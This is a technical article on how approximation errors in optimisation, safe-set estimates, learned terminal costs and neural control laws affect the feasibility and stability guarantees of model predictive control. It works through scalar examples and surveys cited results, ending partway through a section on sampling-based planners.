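# Approximation Error and Safe-Set Guarantees in Predictive and Learned Control

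## Safe sets in predictive control and the assumption of exact optimisation

Model predictive control (MPC) runs a machine or an industrial process by repeatedly planning a short way ahead. At each time step, a computer measures the state of the system, works out a sequence of inputs for the next few steps, applies only the first, and then plans again from the new state. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) traces the idea to a 1963 paper by Propoi. MPC caught on in chemical process control in the 1970s because the processes were slow enough for the computers of the time to finish one plan before the next was due. Roboticists now use it for driving, walking and handling soft objects.

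Predictive control is appealing largely because it can enforce constraints. The planner can rule out any plan that would exceed a reactor's highest safe temperature or take a car off the road. But each plan covers a limited time, and a car can respect every limit for the next second and still be going too fast to stop before a wall. The standard remedy is to make every plan end in a safe set, a region from which the system can respect its limits forever. Textbook proofs then show that the controller never runs out of acceptable plans and that the system settles at its target.

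Those proofs assume that the computer finds the best plan and that the engineer knows the safe set exactly. Working systems often meet neither assumption. Some draw random candidate plans and keep or average the good ones, some estimate the safe set from data, and some use a neural network that imitates the planner. The approximation error is the difference between the exact plan or safe set and what the system uses instead, and the harm it does depends on which step of the proofs it affects.

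### The planning problem

Let x be the state of the system (a list of numbers such as positions and speeds) and u the input. The model gives the next state as x⁺ = f(x, u). The state must stay in an allowed set X and the input in an allowed set U.

A plan is a sequence of N inputs u(0), …, u(N−1), where N is the horizon. Starting from x(0) = x, the model turns these inputs into predicted states x(1), …, x(N). The plan is feasible if

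- every input lies in U,
- every predicted state lies in X, and
- the last predicted state x(N) lies in the terminal set T, which is a part of X.

Each plan also has a cost:

J = ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N))

The stage cost ℓ is zero at the target and grows with the distance from it. The terminal cost F represents the cost of everything after the horizon. The value function V(x) is the lowest cost of any feasible plan from x. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, prove that an optimal plan exists wherever a feasible one does if the model and the costs are continuous, the constraint sets are closed, and the inputs and the terminal set are bounded.

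The controller then runs a loop:

1. Measure the current state x.
2. Find the feasible plan with the lowest cost.
3. Apply its first input u(0), wait for the next state, and return to step 1.

Each plan is a fixed list of inputs, but the computer replans at every step, so the input applied to the machine depends only on the current state. The loop therefore implements a control law, a function from states to inputs, and evaluates it one state at a time. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the horizon, would compute the whole function in advance. Rawlings and colleagues point out that this is rarely practical with constraints or nonlinear dynamics unless the state has few dimensions.

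### Why respecting limits over the horizon is not enough

A system with a single number as its state shows the problem:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with |u| ≤ 1 and |x| ≤ 10

Without input, the state moves away from zero by 20% per step, and the input can move it back by at most 1 per step. Suppose the state is 8, the horizon is two steps and there is no terminal set. Applying the maximum input gives 8.6 and then 9.32, both within the limit, so a feasible plan exists. A third step at maximum input gives 10.184, which exceeds the limit. The violation was therefore unavoidable from 8, but a two-step planner cannot detect this because it does not check the third step.

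The point of no return is easy to find. At x = 5 the strongest push holds the state exactly in place, since 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5. Now let the state be 5 + d, with d positive. The strongest push gives

1.2(5 + d) − 1 = 5 + 1.2d

and any other input gives something larger. A distance d beyond 5 thus becomes at least 1.2d at the next step, and at least 1.2ᵏd after k steps. However small d is, this eventually passes 5 and the state passes 10. The same holds on the negative side. Inside |x| ≤ 5, on the other hand, the input u = −0.2x is always within its limit and leaves the state where it is. The largest safe set is therefore |x| ≤ 5, half of the allowed range.

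A longer horizon narrows the gap but does not close it. An input sequence that satisfies the limits for N steps exists exactly when the starting state has |x| ≤ 5 + 5/1.2ᴺ. The bound is about 7.01 for a horizon of 5 steps, 5.81 for 10 and 5.13 for 20.

The system can enter this gap from outside it. If a three-step planner starts at 4.8 with a cost that rewards being near 9, it may well apply u = +1, which takes the state to 6.76. Some plans still respect the limit for three steps from there, but even with the strongest push back at every later step, the state passes 10 on the sixth of those steps.

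*Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) simulates the same failure in a model closer to a vehicle. The state is a position and a speed, both limited to ±10, the input is an acceleration limited to ±20, and a time step lasts 0.05. The horizon is five steps, and the system starts at position 7.3 with speed 10. Without a terminal set, the first five planning problems have solutions, but the sixth has none and the solver stops with an error. With a terminal set, the controller brakes at full strength from the first step and stays within the limits. Fink describes the start as on the very edge of the recoverable states. In this model, full braking from speed 10 takes ten steps and covers 2.75 units, so the edge is at 7.25, and the printed 7.3 is presumably rounded.

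### Control invariant sets

A set C is control invariant if for every state x in C there is an allowed input u such that f(x, u) is also in C. A safe set is a control invariant set within the allowed states. The union of two safe sets is also a safe set, so there is a largest safe set that contains all the others, as *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) notes. It consists of exactly those states from which some sequence of allowed inputs keeps the system in allowed states for ever.

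One way to compute the largest safe set is to start from all the allowed states and repeatedly remove those from which no input leads back into what remains. In the scalar example, k rounds of removal leave |x| ≤ 5 + 5/1.2ᵏ. These intervals are all too big, so an engineer who stops early has a set that contains states from which the system must eventually violate the constraints. Fink instead starts from the target alone and repeatedly adds the states that can reach the current set in one step. The resulting intervals, |x| ≤ 5 − 5/1.2ᵏ, are always too small, but each one is control invariant, so stopping early only leaves out some safe states. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) offers a method of each kind for linear systems with disturbances. Its outer approximation can be as precise as the user likes, provided the user tolerates a small constraint violation.

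Except in simple cases, the exact set often cannot be computed. *Computation of the maximal invariant set of discrete-time linear systems* (2019) calls computing it exactly an unsolved problem for general non-convex constraints, even when the system is linear. For nonlinear systems, Yin, So and colleagues report in *Safe Beyond the Horizon* (2025) that numerical methods based on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which describes the largest safe set, become infeasible beyond about five state variables. They add that, for this reason, practitioners rarely use terminal sets.

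In the scalar example, the controller can hold the state still anywhere in |x| ≤ 5, so every smaller interval around zero is also safe. In general, though, a subset of a safe set need not be safe. In Fink's system, the square with position and speed both within ±5 lies well inside the set of recoverable states, but it is not control invariant, because from position 5 and speed 5 the next position is 5.25 whatever the input.

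Disturbances require a stricter definition. Suppose the next state is f(x, u) + w, where w is unknown but belongs to a known bounded set W. A set is robust control invariant if for every state in it there is an allowed input that keeps the next state in the set for every w in W. The same input must work for every w because the controller chooses it before the disturbance occurs. If |w| ≤ 0.1 in the scalar example, the edge r of the largest robust safe set satisfies 1.2r − 1 + 0.1 = r, which gives r = 4.5. The safe set is a tenth smaller than it would be without disturbances, and the disturbance bound is a tenth of the input bound. If the bound on |w| exceeds 5/6, no robust safe set exists.

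### The proof of recursive feasibility

Recursive feasibility means that if a feasible plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. The usual proof builds the next plan from the old one. It assumes that T is a safe set, so some terminal controller κ assigns to each state x in T an allowed input κ(x) with f(x, κ(x)) in T.

Let u(0), …, u(N−1) be a feasible plan at the current state. The controller applies u(0). Now drop that input, move the others forward by one place, and append the terminal controller's input for the old end state:

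u(1), u(2), …, u(N−1), κ(x(N))

This is the shifted plan. It remains to check every condition for it.

1. It must start from the current state. If the model is exact, the system is now at x(1), which is where the shifted plan begins.
2. The inputs u(1), …, u(N−1) lie in U because they belonged to a feasible plan. The last input κ(x(N)) lies in U because the terminal controller uses only allowed inputs.
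3. The states x(1), …, x(N−1) lie in X, again because the old plan was feasible. The state x(N) lies in T, which is a part of X.
4. The new end state f(x(N), κ(x(N))) must lie in T. It does, because T is control invariant.

So the shifted plan is feasible, and the same argument applies at every later step. The argument does not depend on the old plan's objective value, so it holds even if that plan was the worst feasible one.

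The terminal set also determines where the controller can start. If T is the largest safe set, |x| ≤ 5, the scalar example has a feasible plan from every state in that set, for any horizon. If T is only the target, a five-step planner can start from |x| ≤ 2.99 and a ten-step planner from |x| ≤ 4.19. This is why Fink recommends a large terminal set.

Predictive controllers can also work without a specified terminal set. Grüne describes results in which the stage cost draws the state towards the target and a long enough horizon secures recursive feasibility for a suitable set of starting states. A safe neighbourhood of the target must still exist, but the engineer need not know it.

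### The cost-decrease argument

Staying within limits is not the same as arriving anywhere. In the scalar example a controller that always applies u = −0.2x is perfectly safe and never moves. The proof of stability adds a condition on the terminal cost. For every state x in T,

F(f(x, κ(x))) − F(x) ≤ −ℓ(x, κ(x))

In words, one step of the terminal controller must lower the terminal cost by at least the stage cost of that step.

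Compare the cost of the shifted plan with that of the old one. The two share all their middle terms. The shifted plan no longer pays the first stage cost, it pays one extra stage cost at the end, and its terminal cost applies to a different state:

J(shifted) = J(old) − ℓ(x, u(0)) + [ℓ(x(N), κ(x(N))) + F(f(x(N), κ(x(N)))) − F(x(N))]

By the condition on F the bracket is at most zero. If the old plan was optimal, J(old) equals V(x). And V(x⁺), as the lowest cost of any feasible plan from the next state, cannot exceed J(shifted). Together:

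V(x⁺) ≤ J(shifted) ≤ J(old) − ℓ(x, u(0)) = V(x) − ℓ(x, u(0))

The value function V falls at every step by at least that step's stage cost. It cannot fall below zero, so the stage costs must shrink to zero and the state must approach the target. Control theorists call such a function a Lyapunov function, by analogy with the energy of a system with friction. A full proof also needs an upper bound on V near the target, so that a state that starts close stays close. Grüne also concludes from the decrease in V that the total stage cost over the whole run is at most the value of V at the starting state.

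For the scalar example, take ℓ = x² + u² and the terminal set |x| ≤ 4, with terminal controller u = −x/4. The next state is then 0.95x. The terminal cost F = 11x² falls by about 1.07x² per step against a stage cost of about 1.06x², so the condition holds. It could not hold on all of |x| ≤ 5, because at x = 5 the only input that keeps the state in the set is −1, which leaves the state at 5 and F unchanged. The largest safe set is therefore enough for recursive feasibility, but the stability proof needs a smaller terminal set here.

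The two arguments rest on different assumptions, line by line:

| Line | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The shifted plan starts at the measured state | An exact model |
| The inputs and states carried over respect the limits | Feasibility of the old plan |
| The appended input is allowed and the new end state lies in T | A truly invariant terminal set |
| J(shifted) ≤ J(old) − ℓ(x, u(0)) | The condition on the terminal cost, at a state that really lies in T |
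| V(x⁺) ≤ J(shifted) | Feasibility of the shifted plan |
| J(old) = V(x) | Optimality of the old plan |

Optimality appears only in the last row. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) use this in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, where they apply the same shift to plans from a neural network and require only that these plans be feasible. The suboptimality, which is the amount by which J(old) exceeds V(x), then enters the final inequality as an extra term that weakens stability but does not affect recursive feasibility. For most of the algorithms in their chapter on nominal MPC, Rawlings and colleagues explicitly make the stronger assumption that the next state is exactly as predicted and the computer can find the global optimum.

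Recursive feasibility guarantees that a feasible plan exists at the next step, but a poor search may still miss it. The shifted plan used in the proof is feasible, so the controller can fall back on it if it has kept the previous plan and has a formula for κ.

### Where approximation enters

Approximation enters most obviously in the search for a plan. When the problem is non-convex, a gradient-based optimiser may stop at a local minimum. Sampling methods such as model predictive path integral control (MPPI) and the cross-entropy method (CEM) try a finite number of random input sequences and can only approximate the best one. If the returned plan is feasible, only the last row of the table is affected. If it is infeasible, the second row no longer holds, and recursive feasibility is lost. Methods that average their samples risk this because the average of two feasible plans, one passing an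 obstacle on the left and the other on the right, may collide with it.

Errors in the terminal set affect the third row. Suppose an engineer estimates the safe set of the scalar example as |x| ≤ 5.1. A plan may now end at 5.1, where no terminal controller exists because the best possible next state is 5.12, outside the estimate. The state violates the limit 22 steps after reaching 5.1, so a short test run would miss the problem. An estimate of |x| ≤ 4.9 has an error of the same size but only reduces the usable range, so the direction of the error matters more than its size. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, use terminal sets that are safe to enter but not necessarily invariant. Their planning problem can become infeasible along the way, in which case their algorithm follows the last feasible plan to its end and then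 switches to a backup controller already known to be safe from there.

Many controllers represent safety or future cost by a function instead of a set. Examples are the terminal cost and the barrier function. A barrier function is non-negative exactly on a safe set, and the controller must limit how fast it decreases. In the scalar example, 5 − |x| is a barrier function. The function 10 − |x| is not, although it is non-negative on every allowed state and negative on every forbidden one. At x = 9.5 the best available input leads to x = 10.4, so every input makes the function negative. Yin and colleagues find that many papers combining barrier functions with MPC propose functions that mark the forbidden states correctly but do not satisfy the condition on the rate of decrease, so the safety theorem does not apply. A function learned from data can violate this condition or mark the forbidden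 states incorrectly.

Finally, the control law itself can be an approximation. A neural network trained on the planner's decisions maps the state directly to an input, without planning or checking constraints. At x = 5 the only safe input is −1. A network that returns −0.99 has an error of one per cent, but it sends the state to 5.01, and the state must then breach its limits within 35 steps, whatever the later inputs. At x = 3 the same error would not matter. Wang and colleagues note more generally that small approximation errors alone do not guarantee constraint satisfaction or stability.

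### Error in the model is a separate matter

All of this assumes that the model f is exact, which real models are not. Rawlings and colleagues warn that disturbances, model error and state measurement error can each destroy recursive feasibility. These errors affect the first row of the table, where the system reaches a state other than x(1), so the shifted plan no longer starts from the system's actual state.

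A model error enters the equations in the same way as a disturbance. If the model is 1.2x + u and the true system is 1.25x + u, the difference w = 0.05x can be treated as the disturbance. The true largest safe set is |x| ≤ 4, a fifth smaller than the model's, though the coefficient is wrong by only about four per cent. Even an exact optimiser using the exact safe set for the wrong model would calculate that an input of −0.9 holds the state at 4.5. The state would instead move to 4.725, and further out with every step.

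The usual defence is constraint tightening, which means planning with stricter limits so that bounded errors cannot violate the real ones. Wabersich and Zeilinger plan for an undisturbed copy of the system with state z and input v, and apply u = v + K(x − z), where the second term pulls the real state back towards the planned one. In the scalar example with |w| ≤ 0.1, choosing K = −1.2 cancels the previous deviation at each step, so the real state stays within 0.1 of the planned one. The correction uses up to 0.12 of the input, which leaves |v| ≤ 0.88 for planning. The planned state then has the safe set |z| ≤ 4.4, and adding the deviation of 0.1 gives 4.5, which matches the exact robust safe set found earlier. In higher dimensions, tightening usually gives a smaller safe set than the exact one.

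An error e in the control law enters the dynamics in the same way as w, giving x⁺ = 1.2x + u + e, and the same defence works against it. An engineer can measure e without running the machine, by comparing the network with an exact solver at many states, and can reduce it with more training or a faster computer. Measuring w requires experiments on the machine, and better optimisation does not reduce it.

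## Feasible plans that are not optimal

An optimiser that has to stop early returns a suboptimal plan. The plan still respects the limits if the optimiser starts from the shifted plan and accepts only changes that keep the plan feasible. The optimiser can then stop at any time, even before its first change. It is less obvious that the machine still reaches its target.

### Improving on the previous plan

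Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings (1999), in *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)*, gave mild conditions under which it does. The main one is that the new plan is feasible and costs no more than the shifted one. The cost-decrease argument then works without any optimum in it:

J(new) ≤ J(shifted) ≤ J(old) − ℓ(x, u(0))

The stability proof now shows that J, the cost of the computer's current plan, decreases, whereas the textbook proof uses the value function V. Suppose the optimiser in the scalar example (x⁺ = 1.2x + u, terminal controller u = −x/4 on |x| ≤ 4) never improves the plan. If the first plan is N steps of the terminal controller, the system follows that controller at every step. The state shrinks by 5% per step and takes 14 steps to halve. The system is still safe and stable, but it is slow compared with the best controller for the same cost, which multiplies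 the state by about 0.41 per step near the target.

A falling cost is not quite enough, however. Let the state be exactly 0 and the plan be 0.5, −0.6 and then zeros. This plan is feasible. It takes the state to 0.5 and back again, and its cost falls at every step, yet the machine has left a target at which it was already resting. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright (2011), in *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust*, therefore require three things of each new plan:

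- it is feasible from the new state,
- it costs no more than the shifted plan, and
- if the new state is within some small distance of the target, it costs no more than the terminal cost F of that state.

F is zero at the target, so the third condition forces every input in the plan to be zero there. Near the target, the condition keeps the inputs in proportion to the state. An optimal plan always meets this condition. A plan made of terminal-controller inputs also meets it, and an optimiser can always substitute such a plan.

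Under these conditions, Pannocchia and colleagues prove exponential stability, meaning that the distance to the target stays below a fixed multiple of its starting value times a factor that shrinks geometrically. They analyze the state and the plan together because the input now depends on which plan the computer holds. Their proof also requires a stage cost that grows with both the state and the input.

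Both results assume a feasible plan at the start, and shifting each plan then provides the next one. Finding the first plan can take a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to a related scheme that falls back on a stored trajectory, arguing that finding its first feasible plan may require solving the original problem.

### Small disturbances

A disturbance or measurement error can make the shifted plan infeasible, and its cost is then no longer a meaningful basis for comparison. Even MPC that solves each optimisation exactly is not always robust to such errors. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, note that some forms of MPC have no guaranteed robustness, and Pannocchia and colleagues cite nonlinear examples in which arbitrarily small disturbances destroy stability.

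Their remedy is to repair the shifted plan before optimising. They assume that if two nearby states both have feasible plans, then every feasible plan for one is close to some feasible plan for the other. The computer looks for such a nearby plan and uses its cost as the new upper bound. Under this assumption, they prove that for any margin, however small, planning stays feasible and the state converges to within that margin of the target if disturbances are small enough. The result covers starting states in a region strictly inside the feasible one. This restriction is unavoidable because, in the scalar example, a disturbance of just 0.01 from x = 5 leaves no feasible plan.

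The proof shows that a tolerable disturbance size exists but does not give its value. The repair assumption also limits which systems the result covers. Pannocchia and colleagues list two cases where others have shown it to hold: linear systems with flat-sided constraint sets, and nonlinear systems with no state or terminal constraints. Neither case includes nonlinear systems with hard limits on their state, where safety matters most.

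Without state limits the repair becomes unnecessary. Let T be the set where F ≤ α, let J̄ be the highest plan cost that the controller will accept, and multiply the terminal cost by J̄/α. An accepted plan then satisfies

(J̄/α) F(x(N)) ≤ J̄, and so F(x(N)) ≤ α

The plan ends in T without an explicit terminal constraint, and any sequence of allowed inputs is a valid starting point. Pannocchia and colleagues conclude that suboptimal MPC has the same inherent robustness as optimal MPC, a result they call somewhat surprising.

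### Measuring the gap to the best plan

A neural network that maps the state to a whole plan has no previous plan to improve on. Its plan may cost more than the shifted one, and then the comparison above fails. Wang and colleagues compare each plan with the best one instead. Write |x| for the distance from the target, and let Ω be the level set of states with V(x) ≤ c. Their theorem assumes that Ω surrounds the target and that on Ω

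- the stage cost is at least q|x|²,
- the value function lies between a|x|² and b|x|², and
- the plan is feasible and its cost exceeds V(x) by at most η|x|² + β, with η smaller than q.

The terminal set and terminal cost satisfy the usual conditions. The shifted plan then gives

V(x⁺) ≤ J(old) − q|x|² ≤ V(x) − (q − η)|x|² + β

The machine gains at least q|x|² by taking a step and loses at most η|x|² + β by planning badly. Since |x|² is at least V(x)/b, this becomes

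V(x⁺) ≤ ρV(x) + β, where ρ = 1 − (q − η)/b

If V(x) is at most c, the next value is at most ρc + β. That is no more than c exactly when

c ≥ β/(1 − ρ)

so under this condition the state never leaves Ω. Applying the inequality k times from a starting state x₀ gives

V(x_k) ≤ ρᵏV(x₀) + β(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ)

The first term dies away. Because V is at least a|x|², the state ends up within

√(β / (a(1 − ρ)))

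of the target. With β = 0 it reaches the target itself.

For the scalar example with ℓ = x² + u² and F = 11x², q is 1. On |x| ≤ 4 the terminal controller offers a plan that costs at most 11x², so b = 11 will do. No controller can get below about 1.95x², even with unlimited inputs, so a = 1.95. Both bounds hold throughout Ω as long as c is at most 1.95 × 16, or about 31. Now let η = 0.5 and β = 0.1:

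| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| ρ = 1 − 0.5/11 | 0.955 |
| Smallest allowed c | 2.2 |
| Final distance from the target | at most 1.06 |

With c = 1 the argument would fail, because the next value could be 0.955 + 0.1 = 1.055. Cutting β to 0.001 reduces the final distance to 0.106. The distance scales with the square root of β, so reducing β by a factor of 100 shrinks the radius of the ball by a factor of 10.

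The condition on c keeps the state inside Ω, the only region where the theorem assumes that the network produces feasible plans. If the state left Ω, the shifted plan would still be feasible, but the network's plan might not be. The condition is therefore consistent with the earlier point that suboptimality does not affect recursive feasibility.

The same network can satisfy the gap condition with many pairs of η and β, because a larger η covers more of the gap and leaves less for β. Wang and colleagues tried values of η from 0.5 to 0.9 on a model of two connected water tanks, with q = 1. Larger values gave a much smaller bound on the final error, but they also bring ρ closer to 1, which makes the guaranteed convergence slower. At η = 0.7, the allowance β was zero over much of the region examined. The remaining positive values lay near the target, as expected, because η|x|² approaches zero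 there and even a tiny constant error in the network exceeds it.

Checking the gap is harder than checking the condition of Scokaert and colleagues. A computer can quickly add up the costs of a new plan and a stored one and compare them, but V(x) has no formula for most nonlinear problems, and the theorem needs a bound on the gap at every state in Ω. Wang and colleagues bound the gap partly from random samples, and note that a bound that allows exceptions does not by itself establish the theorem's premise.

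### Solvers that break the limits on the way

The plans discussed so far have all been feasible, but many fast solvers reach feasibility only when they finish. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) keeps two copies of the plan, one that obeys the model and one that obeys the limits, and gradually brings them into agreement. Sequential quadratic programming replaces the model's nonlinear equations with linear approximations around the current guess, solves that easier problem, and repeats. Stopping either method early can leave a plan whose predicted states violate the model or the limits.

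One approach is to always enforce the constraints on the step of the plan that the machine is about to use. *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) splits a linear problem with disturbances into one small problem per time step and solves these in parallel. After a few rounds, the solutions may still disagree about the later states, but the first-step problem always ensures that the real next state is allowed whatever the disturbance. This guarantees recursive feasibility if the set of allowed states is robust control invariant. The paper's test system, which limits speed to 2 and can always brake harder than the disturbance pushes, meets this condition. The scalar example does not, so its first step would have to end in |x| ≤ 5 instead of |x| ≤ 10.

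#### A few iterations per step

Time-distributed optimisation stops the solver early at each time step. The computer improves its current guess of the best plan with a fixed number m of solver iterations, applies the first input, and carries the guess over to the next step. Liao-McPherson, Nicotra and Kolmanovsky (2019), in *Time Distributed Optimization for Model Predictive Control*, analyse the machine and the solver as two systems that disturb each other. An error in the plan pushes the machine off its ideal course, and the machine's movement changes the best plan, which leaves the solver's guess out of date.

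Let e be the distance between the guess and the best plan, d the distance that the state moves in one step, and L the Lipschitz constant of the best plan (the largest factor by which it magnifies a change in the state). If each iteration multiplies the error by r < 1, then

e(next) ≤ rᵐ(e + L·d)

When the machine moves steadily, the solver's error settles at or below L·d·rᵐ/(1 − rᵐ), where m is the number of iterations per step. For r = 0.5, L = 2 and d = 0.1, this bound is 0.2 with one iteration and 0.029 with three. More iterations therefore reduce the effect of the machine's movement on the solver's error. Errors die out once this effect, multiplied by the effect of the solver's error on the machine, is below one. Liao-McPherson and colleagues prove that a finite number of iterations always achieves this.

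To guarantee that the state stays within the limits, the state must start in a region where the exact controller would tolerate small errors in its input, the first guess must be accurate enough, the disturbances must be small, and m may have to be larger than stability alone requires. Under those conditions the state never leaves the region. The margin comes from the exact controller, and the individual plans need not be feasible. The analysis also assumes that the best plan changes smoothly with the state. This assumption fails for a car that could pass an obstacle on either side, because the best plan jumps from one route to the other at the point where the two are equally good.

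Too few iterations can make the system unstable. In the scalar example, suppose the horizon is two steps, only the input is limited, the terminal cost is 1.95x², and a gradient method starts each time from the previous plan without shifting it. With one iteration per step, the plan lags so far behind that, near the target, the state swings from side to side by about 23% more each step. With two iterations, the swings shrink by about 29% per step. *On the Finite-Time Behavior of Suboptimal Linear Model Predictive Control* (Karapetyan, Balta and colleagues, 2023) gives an explicit sufficient number of iterations for linear systems with input limits only, along with a set of states and plans that the combined system never leaves. Its formula yields about ten iterations for this example, although two are enough near the target. Liao-McPherson and colleagues also expect the numbers from their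 more general proof to be conservative.

Their simulation suggests that very few iterations can suffice. A model of a large saloon car changed lane at 30 metres per second in gusty wind, planning 30 steps ahead. With one iteration per step, its path was almost indistinguishable from that of the fully optimised controller, and the average computing time fell from 0.65 to 0.067 seconds. This was still longer than the 0.04-second time step, so the result shows only a relative saving in computing time. With two iterations, the car also kept exactly to its 7° limit on yaw (the angle between the car and the road), even though the planner treated the limit as a soft constraint, which penalises violations but allows them.

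#### The computation governor

Constraint tightening also makes infeasible plans usable, because the solver can stop once its plan violates the stricter limits by less than the margin between them and the real ones. *Linear model predictive control based on approximate optimal control inputs* (2013) applies this idea to linear systems. In *Suboptimal Model Predictive Control with a Computation Governor*, van Leeuwen and Kolmanovsky (2024) let the margin s vary over time. A large margin lets the solver stop sooner but allows a larger error in the input, so the margin has to balance computation time against input error.

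With v for the square root of the value function, they derive a pair of inequalities with positive constants:

v(next) ≤ (1 − p₁)v + g₁s

s(next) ≤ (1 − p₂)s + g₂v

Here p₁ and p₂ measure how fast each quantity decays by itself, and g₁ and g₂ how strongly each feeds the other. Suppose that v is at most v̄ and s at most s̄. Both bounds still hold at the next step if

(g₂/p₂)v̄ ≤ s̄ ≤ (p₁/g₁)v̄

A suitable s̄ exists only if g₁g₂ is no larger than p₁p₂, which again means that decay must be at least as strong as feedback. The state and the margin must also start inside these bounds, and the target must lie some distance from the limits.

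If an operator asks for a distant position, the old plan becomes a poor guess and the state may lie outside the region where the guarantee holds for the new target. The governor then moves the target only part of the way, or leaves it where it is for a few steps, until the conditions hold again. In a simulated point mass, the solver averaged 311 iterations per step with the governor, against 550 when it ran to completion with the original target. Total computing time fell by a smaller proportion, from 7.64 to 6.10 seconds. Van Leeuwen and Kolmanovsky estimated several of the constants by sampling, so the guarantee in that example depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

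### Errors in the terminal cost

Errors in the terminal cost and errors in the terminal set have different effects, even though the two often come from the same calculation. Recursive feasibility does not depend on the terminal cost, so a controller with the right terminal set can use any terminal cost and still satisfy its constraints.

An extreme case is to omit the terminal cost. Suppose the controller in the scalar example plans one step ahead with terminal set |x| ≤ 4 and F = 0. It then minimizes only the input cost, so it applies no input until the terminal constraint requires it. From x = 1 the state grows by 20% per step, reaches 4 at the eighth step, and stays there under an input of −0.8. The system stays safe but never reaches its target. By contrast, once the state passes 5 under the oversized terminal set |x| ≤ 5.1, no choice of cost can bring it back.

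Smaller errors in the terminal cost act like the allowance β. Suppose the controller uses an estimate that differs from a valid F by at most ε anywhere in the terminal set. One step of the terminal controller lowers F by at least the stage cost. The decrease in the estimate can fall short of the stage cost by at most 2ε, because the estimate can be off by ε at both the start and the end of the step. The best plan's cost still falls by at least the stage cost minus 2ε, and the state settles near the target.

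*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) gives a bound for a learned terminal value in a different setting, with rewards in place of costs and no constraints. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value, where the discount factor γ is less than one. The estimate of future reward is wrong by at most ε at any state. For a planner that looks a single step ahead, the total loss compared with the best controller is at most 2γε/(1 − γ). For horizon N the paper prints

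2γᴺε/(1 − γᴺ)

This is correct for a controller that carries out all N inputs before it plans again. The paper's method replans after every input, and for that the bound should be

2γᴺε/(1 − γ)

Planning N steps ahead is the same as planning one step ahead with an estimate that the model has already improved N − 1 times. Each improvement shrinks the error by a factor of γ, so γᴺ⁻¹ε replaces ε in the one-step bound.

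A small example contradicts the printed bound. In state A, a machine can stay, with reward −p, or move to B, with reward zero. From B it moves to C and remains there, also with reward zero. The best total reward is zero from every state. Suppose the value estimate is correct at A, too high by ε at B and too low by ε at C, and the horizon is two steps. Staying once and then moving to B appears to be worth −p + γ²ε, while moving immediately to B and then to C appears to be worth −γ²ε. If p is slightly less than 2γ²ε, the planner stays. The choice is the same at the next step, so it stays forever. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, it loses almost 16.2 in total, while the printed bound is 8.5.

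The correction matters at the paper's own settings for a simulated humanoid that learns to stand up, with γ = 0.99 and a horizon of 64 steps. The printed bound is about 2.2ε and the corrected one is about 105ε, compared with 198ε for planning one step ahead, so in the worst case 64 steps of planning only halve the loss. Planning helped more in the experiments, where the humanoid consistently raised itself from the floor using only the learned value at the end of a 64-step plan. Choosing inputs greedily with the same value function did not give good results.

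None of these bounds guarantees that the system stays within a limit. They bound the loss of reward, and a violation counts toward that loss only if the designer assigns it a penalty. Suppose that the scalar system incurs a penalty P on passing 10, and that the learned value is correct except that it omits this penalty at x = 5.05. From there, even the strongest push only delays the violation to the 26th step, so with γ = 0.99 the error ε is at least 0.77P. The corrected bound for 64 steps then allows a loss of about 81P. Raising the penalty does not help, because the bound rises with it. If the penalty is infinite, the bound becomes infinite when the learned value omits it at even one state from which a violation is unavoidable.

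## Random sampling as the optimiser

Sampling methods draw many candidate plans at random, run each one through the model, and use the resulting costs to build the next plan. Unlike the solvers described so far, they need neither derivatives nor a way to split the problem into easier parts. They therefore work even when the model is a simulator without usable derivatives, as for a robot whose feet make and break contact with the ground. A graphics processor can also simulate thousands of candidates at once. However, the samples are the only source of information about the limits.

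### The two main algorithms

The cross-entropy method (CEM) dates from the 1990s, when it served to estimate the probabilities of rare events. Walker, Frisch and Hanebeck (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples*, describe how it works as a planner:

1. Draw a set of plans from a Gaussian distribution over whole input sequences.
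2. Simulate each plan and compute its cost.
3. Keep the cheapest few, for example 10 out of 100. These form the elite set.
4. Set the mean and spread of the Gaussian to those of the elite set, and return to step 1.

After a fixed number of rounds, the controller applies the first input of the best plan in the last elite set. Some versions use the mean of the Gaussian instead, which is riskier because the computer has never simulated that plan. Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*, add the mean to the samples of the last round, so it is chosen only if its simulated cost is the lowest.

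Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages all its samples. It adds random noise to the current plan to produce M candidates U₁, …, U_M with costs J₁, …, J_M, and gives candidate j the weight

w_j = exp(−J_j/λ) / [exp(−J₁/λ) + … + exp(−J_M/λ)]

The new plan is w₁U₁ + … + w_M U_M. Williams, Wagener and colleagues (2017) derived a version of this method for general nonlinear models in *Information Theoretic MPC for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and used it to drive a car aggressively with a neural network as the model. After each step, they shift the plan forward by one time step and sample new plans around it.

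The engineer chooses the temperature λ, the sampling spread σ and the sample count M. Lowering λ shifts weight towards the plans with lower cost. If three plans have costs of 10, 11 and 15, their weights are 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24 at λ = 10, and 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005 at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, the lowest-cost plan has nearly all the weight. The spread σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and sets how far the candidates lie from the current plan. The sample count M sets how much the result varies from one random draw to the next.

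### Bias from temperature and spread

Even with infinitely many samples, the weighted average generally differs from the best plan. Take a single input u with cost h(u − u*)², where u* is the best input, and draw samples around ū with variance σ². The average then misses u* by

λ/(λ + 2hσ²) × |ū − u*|

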